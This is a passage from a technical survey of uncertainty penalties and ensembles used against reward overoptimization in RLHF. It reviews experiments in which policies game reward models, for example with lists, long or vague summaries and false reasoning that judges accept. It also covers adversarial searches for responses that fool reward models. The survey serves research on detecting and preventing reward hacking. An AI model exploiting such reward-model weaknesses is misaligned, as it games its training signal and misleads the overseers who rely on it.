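Small ensembles estimate variance poorly. Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of a variance estimated from K models as √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five models and 10% for 201. They still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the later terms of the expansion are even harder to estimate. Their argument is theoretical, so only experiments can show whether any of these rules helps a policy.

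### The first systematic test

The 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, but most later work builds on their design. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences supplied the gold reward. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. The researchers also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among annotators.

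They first tested best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules ended with a gold reward about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%. The minimum and the variance rule showed no overoptimization in either case, but the mean overoptimized with flipped labels.

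For reinforcement learning they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy through many small updates. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it, with no notable loss of gold reward. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. Pessimism therefore worked best combined with a KL penalty, where it let the policy move further from the reference model before its true quality fell.

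Much of the benefit came from using several reward models, regardless of how their scores were combined. Coste and colleagues also counted how often each ensemble's final answers had a higher gold score than those obtained with a single reward model. For best-of-n with noisy labels and 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the mean had the higher score in 72.3% of comparisons and the variance rule in 73.8%. The gap was wider in PPO, with 56.2% for the mean and 63.1% for the variance rule. With the smallest reward models in PPO, the mean was barely better than a single model, at 50.8%, while the variance rule reached 59.0%. The standard deviations of the PPO figures are about 3.5 points, so the variance rule's advantage over the mean in PPO is likely but imprecisely measured.

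The ensemble's variance during training is the clearest sign that the penalty changes the policy's behaviour, keeping it to responses on which the reward models agree. With noisy labels, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximised the mean, but rose by only about 20% under the variance rule with λ = 0.1.

These results were fairly robust. An ensemble of four reward models did about as well as one of five, though an ensemble of three did noticeably worse. A wide range of values for λ worked. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the gold reward remained stable when training continued for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Held-out loss was a poor predictor of which single reward models would lead to overoptimization. The one with the highest loss did not, while some with lower losses did, so a developer could not have used held-out loss to choose one member to replace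 the ensemble.

However, the λ of 0.5 that worked best for best-of-n does not fit the formula λ = 1/(2β). A KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, a hundred times as large, and response B would then score −197. Hahami and colleagues note that the adversary's β and the policy's β have different roles and need not be equal. In practice, a developer who uses a small KL penalty still has to choose λ separately.

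The penalty can steer a policy away from text where the reward model is uncertain, but it does not add facts that neither the policy nor the reward model has learned. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance rule gave a more varied answer, but placed Seattle-Tacoma International Airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is less than 20 miles to the south.

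### Penalising the policy as a whole

All of these rules lower each response's score separately. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) argue that this is more cautious than necessary, because it assumes the worst case for every response even when those worst cases cannot all be true at once.

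The problem shows up in the earlier example of a linear head with no data about the value of code, where a difference of one unit of code had an uncertainty of 1. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of response equally often, one with a unit more code than a reference answer and one with a unit less. A sample-wise penalty lowers the score of both. But if the reward model misjudges the value of code, it overrates one kind and underrates the other by the same amount, so the errors cancel in the policy's average reward.

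Their method, AdvPO, therefore looks for one set of head weights that is worst for the whole policy. Let θ̂ be the fitted weights, and let M be a matrix that summarises the embeddings in the training data. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. The policy's estimated advantage over the reference responses is gᵀθ̂. AdvPO considers every θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂) ≤ b², where b sets the degree of caution, and takes the one that makes gᵀθ smallest. The result is

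gᵀθ̂ − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g)

A sample-wise penalty would take the square root for each response's difference from the reference and then average the results. By the triangle inequality, the length of an average vector is never greater than the average length of the vectors, so AdvPO's penalty is never larger than the sample-wise one. In the example above, g is zero, so AdvPO's penalty is zero, while the sample-wise penalty is b. The two are equal when every response moves in the same direction, for instance when the policy adds a unit of code to all its answers. This case is also more dangerous, because a mistake about the value of code would inflate every score.

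AdvPO applies this penalty during training by adjusting each response's reward. If the policy has drifted towards code, a response with even more code loses reward, and one with less code than average can gain some.

A weakness of the matrix M is that it adds up the embeddings of individual responses, whereas the Bayesian linear head described earlier uses the differences between the two responses in each pair. If both responses in every training pair contained the same large amount of code, code would count as well covered under M, even though the comparisons provide no information about its value.

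In a gold-reward experiment without a KL penalty, where the policies and reward models had 7 billion parameters, ordinary PPO overoptimized but AdvPO did not. The researchers then trained on human preferences and compared answers to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summarisation prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, in both orders, and three people decided the pairs when its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie.

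| AdvPO against | Dialogue: won / tied / lost | Summaries: won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| Sample-wise penalty, same uncertainty | 36% / 39.5% / 24.5% | 67% / 3% / 30% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

AdvPO won more often than it lost in every comparison, but the reference responses explain part of its success. On summaries, its lead over PPO shrank from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also used them, and AdvPO did much worse without them. Zhang, Ton and colleagues do not report a comparison between the sample-wise penalty and AdvPO without reference responses, which would be the most direct test of the theory. For PPO, they chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which may favour an overoptimized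 one, while for AdvPO they also avoided checkpoints where uncertainty kept rising. The mathematical claim that AdvPO is less pessimistic is sound, but the experiments do not isolate how much this improves the policy.

### Penalties from a single reward model

Pessimism can also work without an ensemble. Yang and colleagues used their Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty, then subtracted either its standard deviation or its variance from the reward. The reward model had 70 million parameters, and the policy and gold model were the same sizes as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold reward eventually fell under the unpenalised model, and both penalties improved it considerably. They performed about equally well, though the variance penalty may have been slightly better.

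An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single unpenalised model, and applying the Laplace penalty to each of its members helped further. The combined formula averages the members' scores and their individual uncertainties but doesn't account for disagreement between members, so scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 would receive the same penalty as five scores of 3 if the individual uncertainties were equal.

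Yang and colleagues also give an example of overoptimization from reinforcement learning without a penalty. In response to a request to name a company that gives back to its community, the policy repeated phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The answer scored 7.1 under the reward model and −0.9 under the gold model. They report that their method also works in reinforcement learning, but they present results only for best-of-n.

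Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use ordinary preference comparisons to train a reward model that outputs a mean and a spread for each response's reward. They define a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses, and subtract a multiple of it from the reward during PPO. They used a second reward model, trained on the other half of the preference data, as the measure of true quality. With a standard reward model, measured quality began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. With the penalty, it peaked higher but still began to fall at about 3,000 steps.

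The definition of uncertainty may be one reason. Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 when their means are equal, but only about 0.14 when the means are four points apart. A response with an extreme score therefore overlaps little with the others and gets a small penalty, even though a policy is most likely to have found an error in the reward model at extreme scores. In the experiments, the measured uncertainty rose and then declined. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a shift from exploration to exploitation, but a policy moving towards extreme scores could produce the same pattern.

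Other researchers have changed the form of the penalty. Zhai and colleagues subtract the standard deviation of their diverse LoRA ensemble from the reward, measured relative to the average uncertainty of earlier samples, and keep a separate KL penalty. Gopalan and Banerjee instead weight the KL constraint by the variance of the reward, so shifting probability towards a response uses more of the permitted divergence when the reward models disagree about it.

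### Choosing among hundreds of samples

Best-of-n sampling lets a developer add pessimism after training, without changing the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this by adapting a bonus from research on exploration. The bonus rewards an agent for reaching situations in which a small network predicts badly, because poor predictions suggest that the situation is new. The paper reverses the sign, so that responses for which the network predicts badly are penalised.

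The network is trained to predict the reward model's representation of a response at one hidden layer. It trains on the policy's own responses to problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and needs no labels. At selection time, the squared prediction error serves as u. The method puts u and the reward on the same scale and selects the response with the best combination of high reward and low error.

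They sampled up to 512 responses per problem from a 3-billion-parameter policy. Every problem had a known answer, so their test, unlike most work in this area, did not need a gold reward model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at 512 samples.

| Benchmark | Reward only | Reward and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
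| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward alone peaked at 79.3%, then fell as the number of samples grew. The penalty prevented most of that fall and raised the peak to 82.6%. The penalty also helped on the other two benchmarks, which the predictor had not seen in training, but ignoring the reward model altogether worked best there. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding the reward model's score to the penalty halved accuracy. A fixed penalty cannot correct for a reward model this misleading, and a developer without the right answers would not know how to weight the score against the penalty.

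The results also depended on a strong penalty. On GSM8K, giving the penalty a weight of 0.2 and the reward the remaining 0.8 raised the final accuracy by only about one point, while penalty weights of 0.6 to 0.8 raised it by nine or ten. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's representation worked much less well, reaching 74.9% at most. A predictor with the reward model's full architecture had about half the prediction error of a lightweight version but led to a lower final accuracy, 80.2% against 82.2%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network also learned to reproduce the representations of unfamiliar responses, which made its error less useful for detecting them.

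This u measures something slightly different from the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. The predictor learns from the policy's own responses, so a low error means a response is typical of the policy, whether or not the reward model has relevant training data. Typical answers to school mathematics questions also follow a set format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a wordy, incorrect answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They attribute this partly to the answer's failure to use the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from detecting badly formatted answers, which a simple automatic check could also do.

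### Uncertainty in group-based training

Many developers now train policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and calculates an advantage for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, so one wrong score affects every response's advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, describe four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good answer scores 8, but a wordy one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20 and raises the group's mean to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the wordy one gets +1.66, so training discourages the good answer and reinforces the wordy one.

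Their method, UARM, has the reward model predict quantiles of the rating a response would receive. The median serves as the reward. The gaps between neighbouring quantiles form bands that should each contain an equal share of the ratings. The method uses held-out ratings to find how many adjacent bands an interval needs to contain the true rating 90% of the time. The width of this interval for a new response measures how uncertain its reward is. This calibration step, called conformal prediction, guarantees 90% coverage on average, but only for responses from the same distribution as the held-out data.

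UARM then converts each width wᵢ into a noise variance, sᵢ² = (wᵢ/1.645)². It subtracts the group's average noise variance from the observed variance σ² to estimate how much the true rewards vary. Calling this estimate S², the new advantage is

Ãᵢ = S²/(S² + sᵢ²) · (rᵢ − μ)/S

The first factor is close to 1 for a response with little noise and close to 0 for a very noisy response. If the noise is at least as large as the observed variance, S² falls to a tiny positive constant, and the whole group has almost no influence on training.

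The formula has two problems. First, it overestimates the noise. A 90% interval of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the centre, so dividing the full width by 1.645 gives twice the standard deviation and four times the variance. Second, μ is still the ordinary mean, which the unreliable score has raised. Suppose that in the example above the noise variance is 150 for the wordy answer and 1 for each of the other three. The wordy answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.17, as intended. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.36, because its score is still below the mean and S is now smaller than σ. A mean that gave less weight to uncertain scores would avoid this.

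Pan and colleagues tested the uncertainty estimates on three datasets of rated responses. They kept the half of the test responses that each method considered most certain, and measured how much of the variation in ratings the reward model explained. UARM had the highest results on all three datasets, at 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5%. The best competing methods reached 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5%, and keeping a random half gave 35.7%, 56.3% and 85.0%. So the estimates identify responses whose ratings the model can predict well, though UARM's lead over the best alternatives is small.

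The paper's abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports experiments only on the reward model, not on policies trained with the new advantage. Pan and colleagues list broader tests of policy training as future work and warn that the calibration may fail if the policy's responses move far from the held-out data.

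## Errors that uncertainty misses, and adversarial responses it catches

An uncertainty penalty can correct an overrated response only if the reward model is uncertain about it. For an ensemble, this means its members must disagree. A chance error in one training run usually affects one member, but a pattern in the preference data or the pretrained model can cause the same error in all of them.

### What separate pretraining adds

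The 2023 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues can separate some of these sources of error. They did five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each, then built two kinds of five-member ensemble: fine-tuning ensembles, whose members share a pretraining run, and pretraining ensembles, whose members each come from a different one. They tested both on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that contain only what the source document supports.

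Pretraining ensembles generally did better than fine-tuning ensembles and single reward models. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, with reward models of 3 billion parameters, the chosen summaries beat the starting policy's 90% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and also appeared in many runs with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, the judge's score fell only with the smallest reward models.

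Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare the responses. Its comparisons showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's did. A judge trained on the same data as the reward models can miss some of the same errors, so experiments that use one may overstate the benefit of an ensemble.

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly with smaller reward models on Reddit posts, and taking the minimum generally did worse than the other rules. But as the policy trained, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

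### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways the trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, and ensembles prevented none of them.

The assistant learned to answer in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, with no notable difference between preferred and rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against a pretraining ensemble, about 50% of the assistant's responses were lists. Three of the five ensemble members produced about the same share when used alone. The published curves are for the mean, so they don't show whether a pessimistic rule would have given more weight to the other two members and produced fewer lists.

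The evidence from summaries is clearer, because the errors appeared with every ensemble member. Summaries of Reddit posts became about twice as long, and a measure of copying from the post also doubled. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little on this task, even when their members were pretrained separately. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that every reward model gave higher scores to the same simple strategy.

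Some of these errors began as weak patterns in the data. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and ones that copied more, and optimization exaggerated both preferences. But a developer who compared preferred and rejected responses would have found no similar pattern for lists.

### Why models agree far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the shared errors with earlier research on classifiers. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a classifier switches between answers, but they tend to underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. For a reward model, the boundary cases are pairs of responses with nearly equal scores. Optimization moves the policy away from these pairs, into regions where every reward model may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

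Suppose two reward models have learned that longer answers are better. Model A adds 0.9 points for each extra unit of length, and model B adds 1.1. In the training data, answers differ by about one unit. People like up to three extra units and dislike anything longer.

| Extra length | Score gain, A and B | Predicted preference over the original, A and B | Mean gain minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
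| 1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 71% and 75% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.7 and 3.3 | 94% and 96% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 9 and 11 | both above 99.9% | 9 |

The predicted preferences become more alike as the answer gets longer, so uncertainty measured from them almost disappears where the error is largest. The spread of the scores grows, but only in proportion to their mean, so the penalised reward keeps rising. Subtracting half the variance would stop the rise only at 100 extra units.

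The Bayesian linear head has a similar limitation. In the earlier politeness example, a response with ten units of politeness instead of one would have ten times the uncertainty, but its politeness score would also be ten times as high. The method assumes that every unit of politeness has the same value, and its uncertainty does not account for the possibility that this is wrong.

A distance-aware estimator would raise u as a response moved away from the data, even if all the reward models agreed. Gaussian processes, for example, can return to their original uncertainty far from every training example. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent this kind of shift, and note that Monte Carlo dropout may fail in the same way as ensembles, but they did not test an alternative.

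Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, tested a penalty based on distance. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of numbers, s. Training encourages s to retain information that predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. They then measure the Mahalanobis distance between s and the responses of the policy before reinforcement learning:

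D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of those earlier responses. The formula measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. For example, a shift of 0.5 contributes a distance of 5 in a coordinate that normally varies by 0.1, but only 0.1 in one that normally varies by 5. During training, the method subtracts a multiple of D from the reward.

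Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 to identify responses that were overcautious, irrelevant or repetitive. These responses had much larger distances than the others, but this result depended on the special representation. In an ordinary reward model's internal representation, outliers did not reliably correspond to bad responses, so a developer can't expect the same benefit from adding a distance penalty to an existing reward model.

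The full method also produced better policies than ensembles did, though much of the gain came from the reward model itself. With Llama 3 8B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the full method won 39% of helpfulness comparisons against an ensemble with a variance penalty and lost 20%. On harmlessness, it won 58% and lost 8%. Against InfoRM without the distance penalty, it won 26% and lost 21% on helpfulness, and won 44% and lost 18% on harmlessness. The penalty therefore added little on helpfulness but more on harmlessness. Because D measures distance from the starting policy's responses, it could also penalise a good answer that differs from them, much as the KL penalty does.

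### What a larger ensemble converges to

Training more reward models removes only part of the error, as Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They treat the n members of an ensemble as independent draws from one distribution of possible training runs and average the members' scores. Let r̄ be the average score over infinitely many such runs. The theorem assumes that all rewards are bounded and that training reaches the exact optimum π* of the KL-penalised objective. As n grows, the policy's expected gold reward then approaches that of a policy optimized for r̄, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

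If r̄ equals the gold reward, a large enough ensemble is as good as the gold reward, but if the training runs share a bias, the policy trained on the ensemble converges to the one that is optimal for the biased reward. Suppose training runs overrate lists by one point on average, with random variation from run to run. Adding members removes the random variation but leaves the one-point error. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.5, the optimal policy would favour lists over other answers by an extra factor of e², or about 7.

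The errors that ensemble members share depend on what differs between their training runs. If all members start from the same pretrained model, its quirks are part of r̄ and never average out. Giving each member its own pretraining run lets quirks that come from the random seed average out, which is consistent with the advantage of pretraining ensembles. Biases in the common preference data remain in both cases.

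The proof has two steps. First, averaging n independent scores gives a score whose typical distance from r̄ is smaller by a factor of √n. Second, when the training reward changes, the gold reward changes by at most C times the standard deviation of the gold reward times the typical difference between the two training rewards, all measured on the reference model's responses. In the worst case, C is e^(2R/β)/β, where R is the largest absolute value of the training rewards.

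If R is 3, that constant is about 400 for β = 1 and about 10²⁷ for β = 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, the bound therefore guarantees nothing useful for an ensemble of practical size, although actual ensembles may do much better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments on ensembles, and their theorem covers only the mean.

Pessimistic rules do not escape the problem, because a shared error adds nothing to the disagreement that they penalise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this precise by splitting each reward model's error into a shared part c and an individual part u, which are independent of each other. For J models whose individual errors are equally large and independent:

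- the variance of the average score's error is Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the scores, is Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

The shared part appears only in the first expression. For five models with Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.2, the expected disagreement is 0.16 and the variance of the average's error is 1.04. With Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 2, the expected disagreement rises to 1.6 but the error variance falls to 0.4, so a developer who trusted the ensemble with less disagreement would choose the one with the larger error variance.

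Better analysis of the same scores cannot solve this. If three reward models all give a response 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 3 with a shared error of 5. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that, without further assumptions, scores alone cannot identify a shared error that varies between responses. Detecting it takes outside evidence, such as a human check or a test that verifies the answer.

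### Searching for responses that fool one model

Errors that reward models don't share are easier to find, because the models' scores disagree on them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents Adv-RM, a method that uses this disagreement to search for adversarial responses and then trains the reward model to give them low scores.

Bukharin and colleagues first examined how disagreement relates to quality by training two reward models, both based on Llama 3.1 8B, with different random seeds on preferences labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. On ordinary responses from the starting policy, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement was almost unrelated to quality. On responses from the adversarial search, the correlation was −0.70, so disagreement accounted for about half the variation in gold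 reward.

These correlations are with quality, not error. An estimator could identify every large error and still have no correlation with quality if the reward model were equally likely to misjudge good and bad responses. The disagreement may therefore still be meaningful, but the low correlation suggests that penalising it among ordinary responses would do little to favour the better ones. Gleave and Irving measured error directly and found that it, too, correlated only weakly with disagreement.

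The high figure partly reflects how the search works. The search uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write responses that two reward models disagree about. The first model, the target, should score them above the starting policy's average, and the second should score them very low. The target scored these responses similarly to ordinary ones, so differences in disagreement came largely from the second model. A strong correlation with gold reward therefore means the second model was usually right about which responses were bad.

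The method keeps only responses whose disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If ordinary disagreement followed a normal distribution, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would exceed this threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues counted an adversarial search as a strict success when the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The search succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while a policy trained too long against the target succeeded on about 1%. The overtrained policy's responses were often still good, with minor flaws such as excessive formatting. In this experiment, adversarial search therefore found much worse failures than ordinary training did.

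It also worked against three leading reward models of 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges agreed that the higher-scoring response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the sampled pairs. Each model had a different weakness. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Few of these responses got undeservedly high scores from the other models, as expected from a search for disagreement.

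### Retraining on the failures

Adv-RM turns each adversarial response into a training comparison, in which it is rejected in favor of an ordinary response that the target scores above average. No person has to label the pair, because the large disagreement makes it likely that the adversarial response is bad. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks.

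Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the adversarial responses because they were too similar to one another. This particular search eventually stopped producing successful attacks, but a different search might still find other weaknesses.

The retrained reward models made policy training more stable. With human preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. Adv-RM was also more stable than the plain ensemble mean, the ensemble mean minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation (with the multiple tuned between 0.1 and 1), and a method that trains the reward model to reject responses to unrelated prompts.

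In the gold-reward experiment, the best policy obtained with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best ordinary one. The main benefit was that quality fell much less when training continued. A developer who can tell when to stop training would therefore gain less from the method than one who can't. The retrained reward model also scored only slightly higher on RewardBench, a standard test, with 84.0% compared with 83.3% for the ordinary reward model.

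The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF, which used 224 A100 GPU-hours (32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy). Each adversarial round required training another policy and another reward model, so two rounds brought the total to 672 GPU-hours. However, the procedure produces a single reward model, so the final policy training doesn't need to keep an ensemble in memory.

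Like the ensemble it uses, Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model scores it highly, a limitation Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Its search would not favor the long summaries found by Eisenstein and colleagues, because the second model would also have scored them highly.

### An alarm or a smooth penalty

These results suggest that disagreement is most useful at extreme values. A smooth penalty applies to every response, including the many ordinary ones for which small differences in disagreement are mostly noise. An alarm goes off only when disagreement exceeds a threshold. The developer can then discard the response, ask a person to judge it or, as in Adv-RM, use it to retrain the reward model.

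The success of the variance rule in the experiments by Coste and colleagues fits this interpretation. Because the rule squares the disagreement, it barely penalises small differences but heavily penalises large ones. With λ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.005 points, while a standard deviation of 2 lowers it by 2 points. The variance rule is therefore a smooth penalty that behaves somewhat like an alarm. But Yang and colleagues found little difference between penalising the standard deviation and the variance, so the shape of the penalty may not always matter much.

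Ordinary levels of uncertainty can also be informative. In tests by Pan and colleagues, established methods such as ensembles and dropout were generally better than random selection at identifying predictable ratings, though not consistently across datasets and measures. But these tests did not involve training a policy.

Distance can also serve as a warning during training. Miao and colleagues flag a response when it is so far from the starting policy's responses that fewer than 1% of ordinary responses should be as distant. The share of flagged responses stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as bad responses became common. They propose using this share to decide when to stop training and how to tune the method. A developer could use such a signal without lowering the reward for every unusual response.

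Low uncertainty is weaker evidence than high uncertainty, because the reward may be accurate or every reward model may be making the same mistake.

### Newer and larger reward models

Recent reward models still share errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top-ranked model on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Given two versions of the same wrong answer, all five preferred the direct version to one that began by admitting uncertainty. When the correct answer contained such an admission, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

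All five also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models scored the suggested answer higher in 24% to 63% of cases. Their errors on length varied, however. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, penalised long correct answers too heavily. An ensemble of these models would therefore tend to disagree about length, where penalising disagreement could help, but would agree on preferring overconfident answers.

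A developer who already knows about a shared bias can try to remove it directly. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal representation that separates hedged answers from direct ones, then subtracted the component along that direction before computing the score. The method reduced biases related to hedging, length and position without much loss of accuracy. It failed for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems.

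Making reward models larger has not solved the problem. *HARVE* (2026) compares eight open reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one designed to exploit the reward model. Depending on the model, the good response scored higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Every model did poorly on at least one category, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most categories. On "hedge stripping", one of the hardest categories, one model scored the good response higher only 21% of the time.

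*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern within one family of reward models trained on 26 million comparisons. Inserting sentences into a text fooled the larger models more often, and the 3-billion-parameter model was generally more robust than the 1-billion and 8-billion ones. High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues found meaningless text that the top model on RewardBench 2 scored far above answers from GPT-5.

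Combining recent models as judges helps, but less than combining the same number of independent judges would. Afrin and Shihab use the formula J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) to estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth, where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Four judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones (ρ ≈ 0.56). Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel, so the true number may be higher.

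They also compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, choosing among 32 answers to each. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The minimum and the uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, a difference of one problem. The model that wrote the answers solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so this test could have missed a modest benefit.

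Some newer methods look for signs of error other than disagreement among ensemble members. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one network to produce bad responses that receive high rewards and another, the auditor, to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. The auditor learns to flag a response when its reward is higher than the preferred answer's but its representation differs from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. This could reveal an error that every ensemble member shares, provided that the error produces such a difference.

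Even judges from different model families can share exploitable errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems with four language models as judges, one each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability that the judges gave to "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge. The policy had learned patterns of false reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

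Giving the judge some correct answers worked better than adding more judges. Accuracy remained stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and including it for only 1% still prevented most of the collapse.

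## Why the policy needs a way to decline

An uncertainty penalty changes a policy's behaviour only by lowering the reward for some responses relative to others. If every possible response to a strange prompt is equally uncertain, even a perfect uncertainty estimate can't make the policy decline. The policy therefore needs at least one response whose reward is fairly certain.

### A penalty on the prompt cancels out

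Suppose a developer measures how unfamiliar each prompt is, calls the result u(x), and subtracts λu(x) from the reward of every response to that prompt. The formula for the optimal policy becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) · exp(−λu(x)/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so normalising the probabilities cancels it and the policy is the same for any λ. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state more generally in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective if their difference depends only on the prompt. The free constant C(x) in a reward model's scores therefore does not affect a policy trained on that model.

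GRPO removes the penalty even earlier, when it subtracts the group's mean. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 4, 2, 1 and 1. Their mean is 2, so they differ from it by 2, 0, −1 and −1. Subtracting a penalty of 10 from every score lowers the mean to −8 but doesn't change these differences or their standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. The penalty has no effect on best-of-n sampling either, because lowering all n scores equally does not change which response scores highest.

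A policy has no control over which prompts it receives, so when a prompt is unreliable or adversarial, it can reduce the uncertainty penalty only by giving a response whose reward is more certain. On a strange prompt, that usually means declining, whether by refusing, asking for clarification or handing over to someone else. A request to rephrase can be reasonable even when nobody knows how to score an answer.

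### A worked example

Take β = 1 and a policy that can either answer or decline. The reference model answers nine times as often as it declines, and the mean reward is 2 for answering and 0.5 for declining. If the penalty is λ times the variance V of the reward, the optimal odds of answering are

9 · exp(1.5 − λ(V_answer − V_decline))

The table gives the percentage of the time that the optimal policy answers.

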